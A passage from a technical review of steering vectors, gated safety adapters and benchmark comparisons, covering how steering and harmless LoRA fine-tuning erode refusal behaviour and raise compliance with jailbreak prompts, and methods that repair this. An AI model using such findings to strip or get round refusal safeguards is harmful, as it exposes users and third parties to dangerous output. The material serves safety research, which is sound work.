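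The tests covered two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five goals were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering, while general knowledge or maths scores fell less. Steering five tokens usually gave more control than steering one, but reduced ability somewhat. The formatting results are the most surprising, because the edit ended before most of the model's reasoning and still affected the format of the final answer.

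Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering gave better control on safety and on writing the answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tended to box mathematical answers, so the plain-text instruction had to counteract that tendency.

A stronger edit can partly replace a longer one. To match an edit of strength λ at several positions with an edit at position j alone, the theory suggests the strength

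β = λ × (total attention exponentials at the steered positions) / (exponential at position j).

If five positions receive equal attention and λ = 0.1, then β = 0.5. Among the values tested on OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in attention output. It may not be the best strength for controlling behaviour, because imitating full steering may also reproduce its damage to other abilities.

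The advantage over full steering may be somewhat exaggerated, because the experimenters tried additive steering only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best value for full steering could lie between two of these. It is also unclear how the effect persists. The edit may change some lasting internal state, or it may change only the first few words, which the model then follows. The second explanation fits the refusal example better than the formatting results. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* takes a related approach and trains vectors specifically for interventions on the prompt.

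### A safety adapter with a switch

An adapter that teaches a model to refuse affects harmless prompts too, just as a fixed refusal vector does. *CLEAR* (2026) puts a learned gate in front of a safety LoRA, so that an adapted layer computes

h′ = Wh + g · BAh,

where g is a number between 0 and 1. First the frozen model reads the prompt with the LoRA switched off. A small feed-forward network takes the hidden activations from three layers and computes g. The model then reads the prompt again and writes its answer with the LoRA at that strength. Because g changes from prompt to prompt, nobody can merge the LoRA into the model once and for all, and the controller stays separate.

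The gate and the LoRA train together but on different objectives. The gate learns to output 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with more weight on harmless prompts that resemble attacks and on disguised harmful ones. A second loss penalises pairs in which the harmful prompt doesn't score far enough above the harmless one. The LoRA learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. WAS divides the work in much the same way, but uses a refusal vector instead of an adapter.

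| Llama 3 8B | Unmodified | Full retraining | LoRA always on | Gated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HarmBench) | 32.25% | 2.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 75.06% | 66.34% | 66.72% | 73.46% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.76% | 63.86% | 64.18% | 63.62% |

The gate preserved most of the maths score with almost no loss of safety, but the gated model scored lowest of the four on general knowledge. The benefit was smaller on Gemma 2 2B. The maths score fell from 46.47% to 41.62% with the gate and to 38.21% with the ungated LoRA, and the gated model refused 9.6% of safe prompts, compared with 4.4% for the ungated model.

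One likely reason is that the gate only partly separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. For four sizes of Qwen 2.5, its average score was only 0.07 to 0.24 higher for unsafe prompts, so the LoRA can't have been fully on for one group and fully off for the other. The gate separated the two groups best in the largest of these models, which has 7 billion weights. In that model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 29% to 2%, and the maths score stayed at 82.18%.

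*CLEAR* also tested attacks that make small changes to the Gemma model's hidden activations. At the three layers tested, these attacks succeeded 0.0%, 7.1% and 18.4% of the time against the gated LoRA, and 54%, 48% and 31% against the ungated one. The first limitation the paper lists is that a harmful prompt gets past the adapter if the gate gives it a low score.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also proposes LoRA as a safety patch that can be attached to an existing model. The patch was trained in three rounds, each adding a new group of jailbreaks, for a total of 15 methods. These attacks were fixed in advance, so the patch's performance against an attacker who adapts to it is an open question. Its effect on reasoning models is also an open question.

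The main comparisons in *CLEAR* include neither a learned prompt nor a steering vector, so they can't show whether the LoRA is necessary or whether the same gate would work as well with a refusal vector of 4,096 numbers.

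## What head-to-head comparisons show about control and side effects

Most of the results so far come from a method's own developers, who picked the test, the baselines and often the steering strength. Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test rival methods in the same way and also measure side effects.

### The control and side-effect curve

If a developer can set a controller's strength α, each value of α produces some amount of the wanted behaviour, C(α), and makes everything else worse by some amount, D(α). Plotting D against C for every α gives a curve that starts at zero and usually rises. One method dominates another if it gives more control with fewer side effects.

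A test at a single setting measures only one point on each method's curve. Say method A gives C = 0.6 and D = 0.04 at α = 1, and C = 1.2 and D = 0.20 at α = 2. Method B gives C = 0.9 and D = 0.10 at α = 1. At α = 1, B has a higher C but also a higher D, so neither method is clearly better. But if A's curve is straight between its two points, A reaches C = 0.9 at D = 0.12, compared with 0.10 for B, so B is better at that value of C.

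Methods also measure strength on different scales. In the largest comparison, the best setting on one model was 2 for a PSR controller, 14 for a vector trained on preferences and 140 for a method that follows a learned vector field, so using the same value for all three would test some at full strength and others at almost none.

### What SteerScope measured

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) compares 19 activation methods, two kinds of written prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using a test suite called SteerScope. As in AxBench, the goal is to work an arbitrary concept into answers to ordinary requests. For each of 500 concepts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of responses, with the concept present in only one response of each pair. It also wrote a steering instruction tailored to each concept, which serves as the main prompt baseline. The simpler baseline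 is a fixed sentence instructing the model to bring up the concept even where it makes no sense.

GPT-4o-mini rates how clearly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other metrics track side effects: relevance to the request, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, checkable instructions, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each metric j, the degradation is

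d_j = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the metric,

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average,

D = (d_1 + … + d_11) / 11.

For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, d = 0.2, which adds about 0.018 to D. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics fell by an average of a tenth of their range.

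The other three of the 15 metrics concern training data and requests in other languages. The experimenters tested each adjustable method at between 5 and 14 strengths.

### No activation method dominated the tailored prompt

On both models, no activation method at any strength gave more control than the tailored prompt with an equal or smaller composite side effect. A-PSR, the PSR variant that adds a gated vector at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

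The prompt works at only one strength, and A-PSR can express concepts more strongly, though with side effects, so the prompt didn't dominate A-PSR. The next table comes from a smaller test with 50 concepts and English requests. "Overall" is the AxBench score, the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Gemma 2 9B | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Gain in overall score |
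|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

A-PSR wins on the overall score, which is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's claim that PSR compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. The result changes only when knowledge, mathematics, bias and the other side effects are included. The comparison also depends on the prompt. The fixed sentence got slightly more expression than A-PSR but lost far more relevance, so a developer with a clumsy prompt might well prefer the controller.

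Trained interventions generally had better curves than untrained ones, which get no feedback from the resulting text. But SSV, a single vector trained on the example responses, raised concept expression by only 0.19 on the 9B model and lowered relevance by 0.70.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. On the 2B model, some small edits raised accuracy on general knowledge questions, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Small random disturbances wouldn't have this effect, so the added concept seems to interact with the ability being tested.

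FLAS fell behind prompting here, unlike in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Its overall gain was 0.62 on the 2B model, compared with 0.84 for prompting, and 0.85 on the 9B model, compared with 1.03. Differences in training data may explain much of the gap. The original FLAS learned from over a million responses, while SteerScope's 500 concepts supply 72,000, half of them without the concept. Having less data probably does the most harm to controllers that must interpret any description. FLAS also lost any advantage from training on answers written by the model that judged it, because DeepSeek wrote the training data here.

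### Less training data and other languages

The researchers retrained each method on 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled responses per concept instead of 144. HyperSteer and difference of means kept a relatively large share of their effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

In a separate test that used 24 responses per concept, the overall gain on the 9B model was 0.91 for A-PSR, 1.06 for the tailored prompt, and 0.17 for FLAS. This test sampled text differently from the one in the table above, so the comparison is rough, but A-PSR seems to need a fair amount of data to beat the prompt, which needs no examples.

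The language test used requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average overall gain in the four non-English languages divided by the gain in English.

| Share of the English gain retained | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
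| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

HyperSteer and FLAS failed in different ways on the 2B model. HyperSteer inserted the concept as strongly as in English, but its loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.72, and its loss of fluency nearly tripled, from 0.16 to 0.45. FLAS inserted the concept less than half as strongly as in English (the gain in expression fell from 1.06 to 0.47). Across methods, it was more common to see HyperSteer's pattern, in which the intended effect carried over but the side effects got worse.

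### How far the SteerScope result reaches

Both models in SteerScope are small. The target is also unusual, since few developers want to add legal terminology to unrelated text such as recipes. A safety controller should leave most requests alone, but SteerScope steers the maths problems and knowledge questions too. CAST, WAS and AlphaSteer are designed to avoid such unnecessary steering, and SteerScope includes none of them. It also leaves out DIAL and every kind of learned prompt, so it doesn't show whether trained vectors at the input would work better than written prompts.

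The set-up may have put some of the included methods at a disadvantage. Every single-layer method acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the 2B model and 48% of the way up the 9B model. LoRA and full fine-tuning ran at only one strength, and full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts.

Three of the scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. In an earlier check on AxBench outputs, its ratings correlated with those of five people at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The model is therefore about as good as another human rater, though human raters agree only moderately on this task.

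Equal weighting looks arbitrary, but the main result holds under most other weightings. In over 99.8% of a million randomly drawn sets of weights, no method dominated the tailored prompt. That share fell to 88.6% on the 2B model and 92.1% on the 9B model when the sampling favoured weightings that concentrate on a few metrics.

However, the composite can obscure the side effects that matter most for safety. A controller that raised the jailbreak success rate by 55 percentage points and changed nothing else would score 0.05, less than half of A-PSR's score.

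### FaithSteer-BENCH and the case for one setting

A developer must eventually pick one strength and live with it. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore choose each method's strength once, on separate calibration data, and then apply three pass-or-fail tests:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, with little variation between inputs.
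- **Utility.** Accuracy on unrelated tests may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness.** When the wording or format of the prompt changes, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its probability in the worst case.

The summary results cover refusal in four models, using either a difference of means or a vector taken from a linear classifier. All eight combinations of model and method failed on control. The difference of means passed on utility in every model, but the classifier vector passed in none. Only one combination, the difference of means on Gemma 7B, passed on robustness.

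These verdicts are harsher than the underlying numbers. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the difference of means raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77, a useful gain that falls just short of the required 0.15. Robustness was worst under Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Every refusal score under Base64 lay between 0.46 and 0.51, about what random guessing between two answers would give, so the models may have been unable to read the questions. Gemma 7B passed because its score started lower, at 0.58, so a fall to 0.48 counted as 83% retention. Role prompts and new answer labels changed the scores by −0.05 to +0.13.

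The capability results are more informative. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the difference-of-means vector changed each of four test scores by at most one point. A vector along the main direction of variation cut reading comprehension by 20 points and general knowledge by 14. But the calibration rule was based only on control, and it set the strength at 20 for this vector and 1 for the difference of means. A lower strength might have done much less harm, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one operating point doesn't capture the full trade-off.

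The difference of means looks much safer here than in SteerScope. The task is probably one reason, since shifting a model's choice between two given answers takes weaker steering than inserting an unrelated concept into free text.

### Larger models and other side effects

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) includes Auto Steer in a comparison on Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, turns a written request into changes to sparse autoencoder features. The models answered 171 general knowledge questions under 14 target behaviours, such as being humorous, empathetic or concise, and GPT-4o-mini scored the behaviour.

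| | Behaviour, 8B | Correct answers, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Correct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Written prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

As with SteerScope, Auto Steer gave more control than a prompt but reduced accuracy much more. However, the prompt barely changed the 70B model's behaviour, so the good accuracy there is weak evidence that prompting can control a large model with little loss of accuracy. On the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer improved both behaviour and accuracy over Auto Steer alone. The experiment used only the strengths that the tool chose, so it did not test whether a milder edit would have kept most of the accuracy.

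Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) report results in *SteeringSafety* that seem to contradict this. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion weights to suppress refusals or to reduce bias or false statements, and the average effect on reasoning stayed below 2%. The difference is probably due to their filter, which discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without the filter, side effects often more than doubled.

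Their measure of side effects also works differently from SteerScope's. It is the root of the mean squared change,

E = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²),

which counts improvements as well as losses. If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, E is 0.1, but SteerScope's average is zero. A developer who wants a model to stay predictable has reason to prefer E.

Siu and colleagues found the largest changes in social behaviours such as sycophancy, which got worse by up to 76%. SteerScope measures eleven side effects, but none of these behaviours. Neither *SteeringSafety* nor *FaithSteer-BENCH* includes a prompt baseline, so their results don't show whether prompting would have worked better.

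### Making the same push do less damage

Steering less often can reduce side effects. When Siu and colleagues replaced their filter with a CAST-style condition, they suppressed refusals as well as with no filter, and side effects were about as low as with the filter. The condition didn't work for bias because the bias prompts resembled ordinary ones, so it triggered too often.

Another is to choose a less harmful edit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction and then look for the cheapest way to get there. With h the original activation, x the steered one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1, their method, COAST, minimises

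(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to dᵀx = α and ‖x‖ = 1,

where α is the required alignment. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Directions in which activations are usually large get a high weight, on the assumption that the model relies on them more.

For example, let d = (0, 0, 1), h = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.6, and let Σ weight the three coordinates by 1, 9 and 1. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), whose weighted squared distance from h is 0.12² + 9 × 0.16² + 0.6² ≈ 0.60. The point (0.33, 0.73, 0.6) has the same alignment with d and, apart from rounding, the same length, but its weighted squared distance from h is only about 0.48 because it moves less in the heavily weighted second coordinate.

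COAST finds such points by taking gradient steps during generation, which slows the model by 0.9–4.0%. In tests that suppressed refusals, it kept up to 20% more accuracy than plain vector addition at the same success rate. Almost all of that advantage seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which straight rotation also does. On four models, average accuracy with COAST and straight rotation differed by at most 0.33 points, and each method was ahead on two models. Their success rates differed by at most about two points.

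The cost had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on Qwen 2.5 14B (r below −0.9). But the data points came from steering at many strengths, and any quantity that grows with strength would show some correlation of this kind.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

A developer could also try to predict side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* first measures them, using about 128,000 generated answers for each of three models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, out of 67. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single contrast, between terse answers and longer, more elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance.

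Side effects between two traits are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in effects.

The forecast instead uses

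predicted effect of i on j = (W v_i) · r_j,

where v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i and r_j is a linear probe that recognises behaviour j a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how an activation changes between the two layers. Both W and the probes come from ordinary, unsteered text. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at telling which effects would be large. A better guide to size was how much each behaviour had moved when the experimenters steered other things, and a developer can learn that only by steering.

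## How control methods can weaken a model's safeguards

A steering vector meant only to shorten a model's answers can also make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) added such a vector to Qwen2.5 7B without changing its weights, then gave the model harmful requests, some plain and some inside adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). The average share of these requests that the model answered in a harmful way rose from 24.5% to 32.5%.

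### Overlap with the refusal direction

The proposed explanation is geometric. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, so that r · h measures how far an activation h lies along it. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes this to

r · (h + αv) = r · h + α‖v‖ cos(v, r).

If the steering vector v has length 10 and its cosine with the refusal direction r is −0.2, steering at α = 1 lowers the refusal coordinate by 2 for every prompt. A plain harmful request may start with such a high coordinate that the model still refuses. If an adversarial prompt has already lowered the coordinate, the same reduction can be enough to make the model comply.

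Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a large overlap is unlikely to be chance. For a trait such as agreeableness, some overlap with refusal is expected, since agreeing to a request is roughly the opposite of refusing it. Siu and colleagues offer a more general hypothesis, that a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share directions.

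Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the overlap explanation on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion weights. They built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness (here, confidence in one's abilities as a text model). On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple kinds of adversarial prompt, vectors for some traits raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes across all tests were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

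The meaning of the trait was a poor guide to the result. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised harmful compliance, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with AI lowered it, and so did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. The cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed the change in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength,

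slope = (rate at α = 1.5 − rate at α = −1.5) / 3,

and compared it with the cosine. For one kind of adversarial prompt, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, there was no clear relationship (0.15). The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, but correlations this strong in five models are hard to put down to luck.

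Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. According to their fitted lines, lowering the cosine by 0.1 adds 19.3 points of harmful compliance per unit of strength in Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 12.5 in Qwen2.5 7B, 8.2 in Gemma 7B and 3.7 in Llama 2 7B. The three 7B models differ from one another, so the model family matters as well as the size. The regression also leaves out the length of v, which appears in the formula above.

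A vector's direction relative to refusal also affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced these false refusals as its strength increased, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, increased them sharply.

### Removing the known direction

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed it from each steering vector before adding the vector to the model:

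v′ = v − (v · r)r.

This typically reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 15–25%. For Qwen2.5 14B with one kind of adversarial prompt, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

About four-fifths of the effect therefore remained, although the cosine with r had accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five models. Li and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that refusal seems to depend on several directions, and a vector that opposes r may oppose the others too. The cosine with r would then partly reflect this broader opposition, and removing r would leave most of it in place. The second is that later layers may recreate the removed component.

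### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction to remove from a steering vector. Their method is constrained ablation (it shares an acronym, CAST, with the unrelated method for conditional steering). With u a trained vector of length 1, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (u · v)u,

which the program then rescales to the original length of v. Gradient descent changes only u, and the model stays frozen, so the corrected vector counts as a learned controller even though the original v was a difference of means.

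The training needs a measure of refusal that varies smoothly. Li and Kasneci take a short list R of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and compare two next-token distributions p and q on those tokens alone:

D_R(p, q) = Σ_(s in R) p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)).

Suppose the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after a harmful request, and steering lowers it to 0.4. If D_R counts only that token, it is 0.8 × log 2 ≈ 0.55. If a corrected vector raises the probability to 0.9, D_R falls to about −0.09. Minimising D_R can therefore make the steered model refuse more than the original model.

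| Term | Prompts | What it compares | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests, plain and adversarial | Refusal tokens, unsteered model against corrected steering | As low as possible |
| Effect | Prompts that bring out the trait | All tokens, corrected steering against original steering | KL divergence of at most 0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model |
| False refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusal tokens, corrected steering against the unsteered model | At most 0 |

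The program combines the three in one loss,

L = L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f),

where ε_e and ε_f are the limits from the table. After each step it updates both weights by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(L_term − ε)), where η is a step size. The weight of a constraint grows for as long as the vector violates it and shrinks once there is room to spare, so nobody has to tune the balance by hand for every vector. Correcting one vector took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor for the 7- and 8-billion-weight models.

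Li and Kasneci removed the constraints in turn to see what each protects. All figures are changes from unsteered Llama 3.1 8B.

| Corrigibility vector, α = 1 | Harmful compliance (points) | Trait score (0–10 scale) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Constrained ablation | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Without the false-refusal limit | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
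| Without the effect limit | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Without either limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Training with neither limit effectively produces a refusal vector. The steered model complies with harmful requests slightly less often than when training uses both limits, but it refuses about half of the harmless requests and is much less corrigible than before steering.

### Harmful compliance before and after the correction

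The main results are averages across three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and across plain requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt, all at α = 1.

| Mean harmful compliance | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
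| Constrained ablation | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The original vectors added only 0.6, 1.4 and 8.0 points, respectively, on plain requests. A developer who tested the two steered Qwen models without adversarial prompts would have noticed almost no change.

Training included three of the six kinds of adversarial prompt, and the improvement carried over to the other three. Averaged over traits, harmful compliance after correction was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered rate, even at a strength of 1.5, but some individual vectors did worse. At that strength, the corrected corrigibility vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance by 7.1 points on plain requests and 12.5 points on one kind of adversarial prompt, compared with 43.7 and 47.2 points for the original vector.

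The correction had only minor side effects. False refusals on the safe questions of XSTest rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The corrected vectors kept on average 88% of the intended change in behaviour on Qwen2.5 14B, 105% on Qwen2.5 7B and 113% on Llama. Li and Kasneci take the figures above 100% as a sign that the harmful component had been working against the trait. The rescaling step could explain them more simply. If the cosine between u and v is 0.4, the remainder has 92% of the original length, and restoring that length makes everything left in the vector 9% stronger.

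Whether added or subtracted, the corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer on average than no steering did. For one kind of adversarial prompt, harmful compliance in Qwen2.5 7B fell by 19 points at α = 1 and by 32 points at α = −1. Simple overlap doesn't explain this, because two opposite pushes can't both move an activation towards refusal along the same line. Training rewarded extra refusal at both signs, and it may have found vectors that disrupt adversarial prompts either way. If so, the fall from 35.0% to 24.5% repairs the damage from steering, and the further fall to 15.7% is new protection. Only the repair supports Li and Kasneci's main claim, that a steering vector's harm to safety can be separated from its useful effect.

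### Why a learned direction worked better

The direction that constrained ablation removes depends on the trait. Between pairs of traits on the same model, the learned directions had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84, so they partly overlap. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a fourth vector, the one for sycophancy. This reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector lowered harmful compliance to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

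Removing more than one learned direction didn't help much. For the power-seeking vector on the same model, removing one left harmful compliance 6.8 points below the unsteered level. Removing two left it 8.7 points below but more than halved the vector's intended effect, and removing four or eight was no safer than removing one. The known refusal direction therefore seems to have failed mainly because it was the wrong direction for these vectors. If the problem had simply been that refusal has many dimensions, removing several learned directions should have worked clearly better than removing one.

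The tolerance ε_e lets a developer decide how much of the trait to give up. For power-seeking on Qwen2.5 14B, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 and harmful compliance by 9.9 points. With the tightest tolerance, the vector still raised the trait score by 1.52, and harmful compliance was 2.7 points below the unsteered level. With a tolerance ten times as large, harmful compliance was 4.0 points below the unsteered level, but the trait score rose by only 0.65.

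### Changes across nine safety perspectives

Refusal is only one safeguard. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, covers nine perspectives: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The researchers steered one of the first five at a time and measured how the others changed.

Unlike the experiments above, their refusal experiment removes refusal on purpose and tests for damage elsewhere. Judgements on short ethical dilemmas got worse by up to 26%. Llama 3.1 8B became much worse at rejecting toxic statements about demographic groups and at moral judgement, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed on either.

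A vector meant to reduce hallucination can also weaken a model's safeguards. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it was given, the model became partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased, and less reliable on moral questions, even though they applied the vector only when a condition was met. Hallucination steering also shifted models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reducing one kind of bias sometimes increased another.

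No method consistently had the smallest side effects. Even two vectors with the same goal on the same model could have different side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method that reduced unsupported claims also reduced contradictions of the given text, while another increased those contradictions. Results for one steering vector are therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same goal.

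### Adapters trained on harmless data

Adapters can also weaken safeguards, even when they are trained only on harmless examples. The estimated effect on safeguards ranges from a total loss of refusal to a slight improvement.

In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 LoRAs on between 5 and 200 harmless instructions and then gave each model 50 harmful requests. After training on 200 instructions, six of the seven models complied with every request. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, complied with an average of 68% over three runs, although it had reached 100% with some smaller training sets.

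*HyperSafe* (2026) reports a smaller but still serious loss of safety. LoRA training raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction following and common-sense tasks. Adding a separate safety network with 3–4% as many weights as the model brought the rate below 1%, while task accuracy stayed within one point.

In other measurements, fine-tuning left some models as safe as before or made them safer. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-weight Llama model from 82% to 95%, and SaLoRA, a variant designed to preserve safety, raised it to 99%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked models during training and found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two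 passes through the data and fell later. By the end, two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, an initially fairly harmful 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer, and only a 1-billion-weight Llama model was worse on average.

These results may be less contradictory than they seem. If the damage peaks early, a test after brief training will find more of it than a test after long training. The training data can also affect the result. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety suffers when the harmless training examples resemble harmful ones in their activations or gradients. Scoring matters too, because a count of how often a model starts to comply can be higher than a count of answers that would help someone do harm. Lee and colleagues combined a search for telltale phrases with an automatic judge, and their published examples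 of fine-tuned answers begin with "Sure, here is".

It is unclear whether adapters weaken safeguards in the same way as steering vectors. A small weight change acts much like an activation shift that depends on the input, so an adapter could also push activations away from refusal. Lee and colleagues can't confirm this because they measured how the models separate harmful from harmless prompts only before the LoRA training. They also proposed a fragility score based on those measurements, and Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score of the models that were safe at the start. Only one model stood apart from the rest, so this is weak evidence that the score has predictive value.

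### Safety prompts and comparisons on the same models

The evidence on prompts is much thinner. Li and colleagues, like Li and Kasneci, compare steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models given the same goal in a prompt. Prompting Qwen to be more corrigible might also make it comply with more harmful requests, in which case the trait would be partly responsible, not just the vector. The result for the brevity vector suggests that the trait isn't the whole explanation, but only a test with prompts could separate the trait's effect from the vector's.

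Such a test would still not show how well a prompt written to keep a model safe holds up. An instruction given once tends to lose its effect in a long conversation, and Zhu and Zhu found that steering made models refuse harmful requests more reliably than prompting did. Both findings give some reason to doubt safety prompts, but neither measures how well they protect against a user who is trying to defeat them. There is even less evidence on learned safety prompts, because *CLEAR* left them out of its comparison of safety adapters.

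*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests steering, written prompts and LoRA on the same two models. For each of 50 concepts, it uses 20 requests to check for harmful compliance and 20 to check for false refusals. But all three methods are used to insert a concept into the text, so the test measures accidental damage to safety, not the strength of a safety prompt. The ranking of methods by false refusals also had little or no agreement with their rankings on most other side effects, so a low average across side effects is weak evidence about refusal.

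Li and Kasneci tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, as did Lee and colleagues. Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests averaged 12.5% with steering vectors in one study and reached 100% after harmless LoRA training in the other. The studies used different requests and judges and didn't match the strength of their interventions, so the gap doesn't establish that LoRA training is more dangerous than steering.

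*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on four models of 8 to 32 billion weights, but the fine-tuning data were insecure code, which is not harmless. Its paired examples for Qwen3.5 27B show the fine-tuned model refusing a request that the steered model answers harmfully. The experimenters selected the pairs for that contrast, so the examples don't show how often it happens. A fairer comparison would use a prompt, a vector and a LoRA to make the same model equally brief or equally corrigible, and then count the harmful answers under each.

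## Whether a separate controller makes a model safer

Besides the results on GPT-2, Brown and colleagues had a general argument for keeping control separate from the language model. Extended to safety, it has four premises:

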